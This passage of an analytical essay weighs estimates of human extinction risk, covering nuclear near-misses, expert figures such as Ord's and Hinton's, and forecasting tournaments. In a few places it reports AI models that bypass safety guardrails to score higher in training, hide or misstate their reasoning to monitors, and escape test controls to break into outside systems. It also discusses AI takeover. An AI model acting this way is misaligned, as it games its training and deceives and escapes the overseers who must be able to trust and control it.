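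The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes little difference to estimates of natural risk. If Thomas is right, the published bounds hold. If the shadow is real and observers arise by a single chance step, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two. Only someone who thinks that science could hardly have developed early has reason to discard them.

### The record since 1945

Humanity has survived for 81 years since the first atomic bombs. The table compares what those 81 years and humanity's much longer history can show about a constant risk.

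| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries | Chance of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 99.9% |
| 1% | Two in a billion | 99% |
| One in six | Practically zero | 86% |
| 50% | Practically zero | 57% |
| 90% | Practically zero | 15% |

If existential risk since 1945 had been one in six per century, which is Ord's estimate for this century, humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving to 2026. Survival is therefore only weak evidence against that estimate. Someone who in 1945 thought a one-in-six risk and no risk equally likely should now give the one-in-six risk a 46% chance of being right. If they had instead thought a 90% risk per century and no risk equally likely, they should now give the 90% risk only a 13% chance.

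Humanity's survival since 1945 is evidence against only very high extinction rates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues called a natural extinction rate improbable if it made humanity's survival so far a tenth as likely as negligible risk would. By that standard, survival since 1945 rules out only rates above about 94% per century.

Even this limit applies only to dangers present throughout the 81 years, so it does not cover superhuman AI or newly engineered pathogens.

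### What nuclear near-misses add

Near-misses might reveal more about future risk than the fact that no nuclear war has happened. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons.

One close call took place during the Cuban missile crisis. As Lewis and Aghlani (2016) recount in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Soviet Union sent four submarines to the Atlantic, and they arrived in the week the American blockade of Cuba began. All four were authorized to launch a nuclear attack without further orders from central command. By one crew member's account, when American forces harassed one submarine with depth charges, its captain wanted to ready his nuclear torpedo, but fellow officers calmed him down.

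In September 1983, a technical fault caused the Soviet early-warning centre at Serpukhov-15 to report American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented disaster by their own judgement, often against protocol. But the same cases can also be read more reassuringly, as evidence that people with nuclear weapons are reluctant to use them and tend to doubt alarms. Thirteen incidents without a nuclear strike are too few to show which reading is right. Laplace's rule would give the next incident a one in fifteen chance of leading to a strike, but it treats a faulty computer chip and a confrontation at sea as equally dangerous.

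In *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, Alfano (2026) estimates the yearly risk of a full nuclear exchange by multiplying the number of near-misses per year by the chance that one escalates that far. Alfano counts seven near-misses in the Cold War, about one every six years. At that rate, a 1% chance of escalation would give a yearly risk of about 0.17%, and a 10% chance would give 1.7%. Alfano's own range for nuclear forces on high alert is roughly 0.1% to 2% a year, or between 10% and 87% per century. Alfano acknowledges that these results depend on assumed chances of escalation and that there are too few near-misses to narrow them.

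The number of incidents is also uncertain, partly because little is publicly known about those in China or North Korea, as Lewis and colleagues note. Bennett, in a chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk, identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them, and thirteen separate close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. A broader definition of an incident raises the count, but the average incident is then less likely to lead to war.

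The choice of list of incidents also affects how much the danger seems to have fallen. Alfano finds only one incident after 1991, so the yearly rate drops by about 80% from its Cold War level. Lewis and colleagues find three, including two crises between India and Pakistan, so the rate drops by less than half.

Alfano suggests that the anthropic shadow may hide the worst cases. That seems a minor problem for nuclear war, because most such wars would probably leave people alive to record them. For the same reason, a high risk of nuclear war does not imply a high risk of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight, and leave roughly three billion alive. Another team expects less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins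 judge that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how much the extinction risk from nuclear war depends on the chance that such a war would lead to extinction. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their loosest upper bound on the yearly risk from natural causes. If one in ten did, the risk was at least one in 30. Nobody has data that could decide between these two assumptions, and the chance that survivors would never rebuild is just as hard to estimate.

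Natural extinction risk is easier to project than anthropogenic risk because natural hazards change slowly. On the loosest bound, it should add no more than about 1.4% to extinction risk over the next two centuries, and probably adds less than 0.25%. Any much higher estimate has to come from anthropogenic risk or from modern conditions that make natural hazards worse. Humanity's survival so far is equally compatible with an anthropogenic danger that ends by 2050 and one that lasts beyond 2200.

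## Estimates by individual experts for the next decade and the next century

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about anthropogenic risk, so most estimates of that risk come from experts' personal judgement. Aird (2020) collected dozens of these estimates in an online database, the source of every entry up to 2020 in the table below. The later figures come from interviews and online posts. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes the post in which Hubinger gave his figure of over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, gave the Guardian a range of 10% to 20% in October 2026, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. MacAskill gave his latest figures in May 2026, in comments on Hutchinson's forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026).

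| Who | Date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, philosopher | 1996 | Human extinction | Next five centuries | 30% or more |
| Martin Rees, astronomer | 2003 | Present civilisation fails to survive | To 2100 | 50% or more |
| Oxford conference (median) | 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% |
| MacAskill | 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | 21st century | 1% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | One in six |
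| Fodor | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | 0.05% |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" with AI | None given | 25% |
| MacAskill | May 2026 | Something stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars | To 2100 | Under 1% |
| MacAskill | May 2026 | Something meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation | To 2100 | Over 50% |
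| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | October 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% |

The oldest entries are now mainly of historical interest. Participants in the 2008 survey put the risk of extinction from molecular nanotechnology weapons at 5%, the same as from superintelligent AI. In 2020, Ord included nanotechnology in a group of five "other" risks that he put at 2% in total, and none of the 2026 figures in the table concerns it. Since experts' main worries can change this much in under two decades, a list of the technologies that will threaten humanity in the 2150s deserves little trust.

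### Matching the event and the period

Rees's 50% and Ord's one in six are compatible because Rees's estimate includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity later recovers, while Ord's covers only the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. If civilisation collapsed in 2080 and the survivors rebuilt it by 2400, the collapse would count only towards Rees's estimate.

Hubinger's estimate can be compared directly with Ord's because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe and the decade to 2036 lies within Ord's century. Hubinger's figure therefore implies a risk of existential catastrophe from AI of more than 10% by 2120, while Ord estimated about 10%. To roughly agree with Ord, Hubinger would have to believe that AI poses almost no danger after 2036 and almost never causes a catastrophe that people survive.

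MacAskill's two figures for 2026 cover the same period but differ by a factor of more than fifty. One is under 1% because he thinks that AI systems that took power from humanity would still settle space, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. The other is over 50%, and it counts lasting changes for the better as well as catastrophes.

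Neither number is an estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. An AI takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, but it would not stop life from Earth reaching the stars. A reader who compared only the numbers might also think MacAskill's view had not changed since 2019, when he put existential risk this century at 1%.

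In the same discussion, MacAskill wrote that if AI disempowers humanity, humans will more likely than not still exist after 2100, and he might put the chance at 80% or more. He reasoned that keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so they would survive if even a few AI systems cared slightly about it. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, replied that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result.

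This disagreement greatly affects any conversion between the chance of disempowerment and the chance of extinction. With MacAskill's 80%, a 10% chance of disempowerment gives a 2% chance of extinction by 2100. If AI could kill everyone only after taking power, someone who accepted both the 80% and Hubinger's figure would have to put the chance of disempowerment above 50%.

The time periods that estimates cover cause similar problems. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate but added that nobody knows how to make a proper one. He also said he used to think the catastrophe might come in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. He was already giving about 10% in 2023, so his probability has changed much less than his dates.

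Under constant-hazard extrapolation, that change of dates would greatly change the two-century estimate. A 10% risk spread over 40 years is 2.6% per decade, which over two centuries gives 41%, while a 10% risk in a single decade gives 88%. But if the 10% is a transition risk, an earlier date leaves the total unchanged. Hinton's statements fit the second reading better.

Hubinger's figure does not look like a steady rate either. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, so most of his 10% must come from more capable systems later in the decade. Maxwell also includes the condition "without proper safeguards", which is missing from the post as Stanciuc quotes it. A 10% forecast that assumes proper safeguards are missing would be less alarming than an unconditional one.

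### How Ord reached one in six

Ord estimated the risk from each cause separately and usually rounded to the nearest power of ten. These are his figures for the hundred years from 2020, along with whether he thought four of the risks had risen or fallen by 2024.

| Cause | Estimate in 2020 | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
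| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | |

If the causes are independent, their risks combine to about 18%, close to his one in six. AI accounts for more than half of the total, and without it the risk would be about 9%.

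The evidence behind Ord's figures is uneven. For natural risks, he could use humanity's long survival as evidence. He kept his estimate of the risk from nuclear war low partly because there was no known scientific mechanism by which an all-out war with existing arsenals would cause human extinction. For AI he had no comparable track record, so he relied mainly on arguments about how a system might seize control of the future.

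Ord said his estimates should be of the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times higher or lower. Changing the AI figure alone by that much would put the total anywhere between 12% and 36%. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), found even this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He also couldn't tell whether "unaligned AI" included either people misusing an obedient system or a gradual handover of power to machines.

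Ord's one in six estimate covers only the period up to 2120. His only longer-term estimate is an even chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe. Together, the two imply a risk of about 40% after 2120 if humanity avoids catastrophe until then. That is an upper limit because, in Aird's database, the even chance is of both avoiding catastrophe and achieving something close to the best future open to humanity.

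If the AI risk came only once and every other risk in the table continued at its present rate, the second century would carry a risk of 9%, and the cumulative risk over two centuries would be 25%. But at 9% per century, the cumulative risk after 2120 would pass 40% within six centuries. Ord's two figures are therefore consistent only if the other risks also eventually fall, including those from engineered pathogens and from inventions nobody has yet thought of. He gives humanity a fair chance of reaching lasting safety, but his figures are not independent evidence that it will.

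In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed the risk from four of the causes without giving new numbers. He thought none of these risks had changed very much.

Climate risk had fallen for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that people brought about the first improvement, while the second was a discovery that the danger had been smaller all along.

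He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He expected arsenals to grow, which could weaken his original reason for a low estimate.

The news on pandemics was mixed. Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record for any vaccine was ten years. But Britain and America spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued much as before, and more people might learn to build biological weapons by using language models.

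Ord thought that competition between companies had increased the risk from AI and that new government interest had reduced it. He was somewhat reassured by the shift from game-playing agents to language models, which were not inherently agents and were trained on a great deal of text about human values. He also suggested that systems trained on human writing might level off near human ability.

Later developments have contradicted this last part of the talk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the older game-playing agents, now drives much of the progress in language models.

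### Fear inside the AI companies

Hubinger gave his figure in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. This forecast is conditional, so deriving an overall probability from it also requires an estimate of how likely companies are to build superintelligence without that alignment.

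Two months later, more than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources described models that bypass safety guardrails to score higher in training and hide their reasoning from human monitors or write a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might hold back.

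These accounts are good evidence that people close to the technology are worried, and they identify specific failures of control, but they don't include an estimate of how often such failures would end in catastrophe. Two employees might agree about the next two years but expect very different levels of risk in the 2040s because only one of them thinks the problem can be fixed.

### The case that the figures are too high

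Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to the CBS News article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train AI, so he has a commercial interest, but his complaint about the lack of a scientific basis is serious. Hinton answered that he was not making a prediction but trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He compared the figure to a 10% chance that a car will overturn, which would keep anyone from getting in. This works well as a reason for caution, but nobody should multiply his number over twenty decades, because he never offered it as a measurement.

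Some security specialists agree that the recent incidents are alarming but interpret them differently. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that such cases have generally been security incidents, and he thinks better security practice is the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. His view is a reason not to treat a break-in as a small-scale version of an extinction event, but it doesn't settle how dangerous later systems will be.

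Fodor's estimates are the lowest of those that respond directly to Ord. His 0.05% for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's figure, but it covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out misuse. His 0.0002% for engineered pandemics is more than 16,000 times lower, but it covers only extinction. Fodor warned that nobody should take these numbers very seriously and said he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* took a middle position in October 2026. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), the commission found that nuclear war and malicious use of AI could each cause extinction this century but called the likelihood of both "low". That word could cover both Fodor's figures and much higher ones.

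A broader objection is that no estimate of this kind deserves much trust. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability from similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar cases nor a reliable theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that figures for deaths caused by AI so far would not help much, because they would probably yield a very low chance of extinction that applies only to present technology.

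There is no scored record of anyone's forecasts of human extinction, and a good record on other questions is a poor substitute, especially for very small risks. The essay imagines one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows them but never gives a figure below 1%. On one standard scoring rule, the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second. The problem is severe when distinguishing 1% from one in a million. It would be easier to detect someone who regularly gave 10% to events that happen 1% of the time, but only on questions whose outcomes become known.

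### Selection, anchoring and the years after 2100

People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and those who think it might kill everyone are more likely to work on its safety. The essay argues that both tendencies raise published estimates. Ranking many poorly understood threats has a similar effect, since the expert will often have overestimated the danger of those at the top. There may also be some bias in the other direction, since employees of AI companies have money at stake, and Coxon wrote that many senior people sound more measured in the press than in private.

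The estimates are not independent. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length. Ord gave 10% for AI over a century, Hinton has given 10% over periods of very different lengths, and Hubinger gives slightly more than 10% for a single decade. Christiano also gave 10% in 2019, for the share of the future's expected value that alignment failures would destroy, and called it "kind of a random number". Experts who give the same figure for different events and periods probably mean something like "too likely to ignore". Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

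None of this shows that the risk is small. If there is no sound basis for an estimate of 10%, there is none for 0.001% either, and Hinton told the BBC it would be silly to claim the chance was only 1%. The figures are useful as a record of what informed people believe and why they are worried, and the near-term ones are high enough to justify precautions even when reduced substantially to allow for bias.

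These estimates are much less useful for the second century, because hardly any of the experts address it. Aird's database converts several estimates into rates per century. For example, Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes 6.9% per century. This assumes that the risk is the same in each century, but Leslie's figure would fit a 30% risk in the first century and none afterwards equally well. One entry, from 2016, concerns a nuclear war in the next 200 years, but Aird wasn't sure whether "200" was a misprint for 100.

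The *Lancet* commission is a rare exception because it sees climate breakdown as a real extinction risk in the centuries after 2100, according to *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026). Ord gave climate change only a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120, and has since revised his view of that danger downwards. Both views could be right if most of the harm comes after 2120.

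## Forecasting tournaments that ask about several dates

When the same person estimates the risk for several dates, subtracting each estimate from the next shows how much risk they expect in between. An estimate for only one date doesn't show how they expect the risk to change over time. The largest attempt to collect forecasts for several dates was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

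### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

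Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined a team of either superforecasters or experts. Each superforecaster team later merged with an expert team, and the members argued again and revised their forecasts, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results in an economic model. Participants could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

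Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 in time to award prizes in 2022. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more the closer they came.

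This method gives higher scores to participants who know other people's opinions, but they may not know more about the future. Rose Hadshar reports in a post written with the institute that participants who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting each other's forecasts, while the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they might know each other's views well without being better judges of extinction risk.

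The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Both categories leave out existential catastrophes that most people survive. The table gives the median forecasts. Its last two columns give the average added risk per decade in each period, which is close to the hazard rate when risks are this small.

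| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per decade, 2030–2050 | Per decade, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.015% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.54% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.36% | 0.28% |
| Catastrophe from AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
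| Extinction from any cause, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.15% | 0.14% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Experts from all fields put the total risk by 2100 at 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

### Risk per decade

The AI experts' figures imply that extinction risk from AI peaks between 2030 and 2050 and then falls by about 30%. The superforecasters' figures imply a far lower risk, but one that is almost five times higher per decade after 2050 than before.

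Assuming a constant hazard would have misstated both groups' forecasts for 2100. Extending the experts' rate for 2030 to 2050 through the rest of the century gives 3.8% by 2100, but they forecast 3%. The same calculation gives about 0.1% for the superforecasters, roughly a quarter of their forecast. The error is larger when the extrapolation starts from the 2020s. The experts' 0.02% by 2030, extended at a constant rate, gives about 0.2% by 2100, a fifteenth of their forecast. In 2022 these experts thought nearly all the risk lay more than a decade away, whereas Hubinger's 10% places much of it within a decade.

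These rates are only a rough guide, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. Suppose one forecaster gives 0% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, a second gives 1% for both dates, and a third gives 2% for both. The median rises from 1% to 2%, although two of the three forecasters expect no added risk between 2050 and 2100.

The experts' peak is also fragile. Only 29 experts answered the question, and the peak would disappear if their median for 2050 were below about 0.9% instead of 1.1%. The rise in the superforecasters' figures is more robust, because there were 88 of them and their median for 2050 would have to be more than three times higher to remove it.

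For AI catastrophes, however, the superforecasters agree with the experts that the risk per decade falls after 2050, though they think a later catastrophe is more likely to leave almost nobody alive. Their estimate of extinction risk is about 4% of their estimate of catastrophe risk for 2030 to 2050, and 25% for 2050 to 2100. The tournament's sceptics argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Killing them might become easier as the technology improves, which would explain why the percentage rises.

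The superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk looks almost constant, at about 0.15% per decade, but this is weak support for a constant hazard. Their median estimates for AI, nuclear war and natural causes add up to only 0.04% by 2050, against a total of 0.3%, and to 0.46% by 2100, against 1%. The tournament asked about the total separately, and the superforecasters evidently did not add up the causes to get it. Engineered pathogens may explain some of the gap. The organisers left them out of the main tournament because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information. In a later survey, though, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at just 0.01% by 2100.

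Commenters on the institute's announcement raised further doubts about the levels of the forecasts. One pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another cited the finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A third noted that in a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected tournament participants less, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A bias that multiplied all of a person's answers by the same factor would change the estimated level of risk but not whether it rises or falls over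 time.

### The same forecasters on the 22nd century

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered a few questions covering dates as late as 2200. For one question, they had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The survey's definition of AGI was cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has a comparable effect. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The median AI expert gave 6% and 7%.

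For the experts, this is close to a pure transition risk. They put six percentage points of risk in this century and one in the next, so extending this century's rate to 2200 would badly overstate their forecast. The superforecasters' answers look more like a state risk. If AGI arrived between 2030 and 2070, their 1% would cover the three to seven decades left before 2100, or about 0.15% to 0.33% per decade. Their figures for the following century imply about 0.2% per decade, which is within that range.

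A second version of the question assumed a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 instead of AGI. The superforecasters gave the same answers as before, but the experts gave 3% by 2100 and 5% by 2200. Their estimate therefore fell only from 3% for the period up to 2100 to 2% for the following century, compared with a fall from 6% to 1% in the first version. With so few experts and such small differences, this contrast may be mostly noise.

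Hadshar infers from the answers that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of AI extinction risk, from 0.225% to 1%, if they assume AGI by 2070. This is uncertain because the follow-up question, as she quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction without restricting the cause to AI. The two groups' answers, 1% and 6%, also match their totals for all causes in the main tournament. If participants took the question to cover every cause, assuming AGI may have changed their estimates very little.

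### Sceptics and concerned experts in 2023

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument and a financial incentive to persuade hardly changed either group's views. The institute therefore tried a smaller, more intensive exercise in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

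The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated on a forum and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's positions. Over the project, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned. A gap was expected because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, but two months of discussion closed little of it.

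The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% because they now gave more weight to takeovers that people survive. That change would not necessarily lower the risk under Ord's wider definition.

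A participant then suggested a survey on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction from AI, the population falling below half its 2023 level, and average life satisfaction in the median country falling below 4 out of 10. The median country had scored about 5.7 in recent years. The groups almost agreed on this question. The sceptics' median forecasts implied a 30% chance of at least one such harm, and the concerned group's implied 40%.

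The sceptics still thought AI was unlikely to end humanity. Extinction contributed less than a tenth of a percentage point to their roughly 7.6% risk of these harms before 2100, while low life satisfaction contributed about 6.5 points and a large fall in population about one. For the concerned group, extinction was the largest component. The survey did not require low life satisfaction to be permanent, so the 30% is not an estimate of existential risk. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, whose forecasts otherwise resembled those of the concerned group, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general and found the report's focus on it confusing.

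The survey shows when each group expects the harms to occur. The last two columns of the table convert the median answers into a hazard rate per century, given that none of the harms has already happened.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned, per century | Sceptics, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 43% | 10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 3% |

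The concerned participants expect something close to an early peak in risk. If their rate for this century continued, the cumulative risk by 2200 would be 63%, but their answers add up to 38%. The sceptics expect a later peak. Rosenberg and colleagues describe them as spreading their probability more evenly over the thousand years, but the last period is more than eight centuries long, so the sceptics' rate is highest between 2100 and 2200. Extending their rate for this century gives 17% by 2200, slightly less than the roughly 20% their answers add up to.

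These figures also come from separate medians, and the sceptics' three add up to 40%, while their median answer for no harm at all implies 30%. With 11 people in each group, the exact rates mean little. But the concerned group puts about nine tenths of its risk before 2100 and the sceptics put about a fifth of theirs there, a difference in timing too large to dismiss on the same grounds.

The groups gave the same kind of answer when they named the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, although three sceptics said never. Several participants added that this displacement would not necessarily be bad.

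The sceptics' median chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90%, about the same as the other group's 88%. But the sceptics expected a long delay between that point and real power, because some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and companies would take time to put new systems to use. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely. One sceptic said their view "would be substantially different" if the question concerned the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

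Many of the sceptics thought the danger from AI was real but would come later, and some considered even a 1% risk of extinction high, so quoting only the 0.12% could give the false impression that they thought AI was safe. Their forecasts support neither the time of perils hypothesis over the next few decades nor a low risk in the 2100s.

### Forecasts for every year

Estimates for three or four dates show only roughly how risk changes over time. In 2020, eight contributors to an online discussion instead each drew a full probability distribution for the date of an existential catastrophe. The average of their distributions gave a 19.3% chance of catastrophe before 2120, with the highest risk in 2040.

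Several forecasters began with a forecast of when AGI would arrive, multiplied it by the chance that its arrival would go badly, often about 50%, and added a small background risk from other causes. The peak in 2040 is therefore largely a forecast of when AGI will arrive. If AGI comes a decade earlier than they expected, the peak will come earlier too.

One contributor was uneasy about their curve, which implied that the 2030s were seven times as dangerous as the 2090s. They started from the assumption that the two decades were equally dangerous, and doubted that the evidence was strong enough to justify such a large difference. But they thought that treating the 2190s and 2290s as equally dangerous too would soon lead to an unreasonable distribution. They ended by saying that they did not know.

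The averaged curve can't settle that question, because the other 80.7% combines catastrophes after 2120 with no catastrophe ever.

### How the forecasts have done since

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

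By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

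Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no nuclear attack in the next three years will usually be right whether the yearly risk is 0.01% or 2%, so its success does not support assuming a constant hazard over two centuries.

More recent forecasts repeat the error about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions covering the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies were already making $100 billion a year by July.

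Todd made formal forecasts for LEAP, a newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 the score was 94%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million award, was about 2054. Mills reports that AI has already solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

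Some forecasts failed, but most forecasters, including Todd, had expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. The LEAP forecasts he scores run no later than 2030, so they test beliefs about how fast AI will advance, not about risk after 2050.

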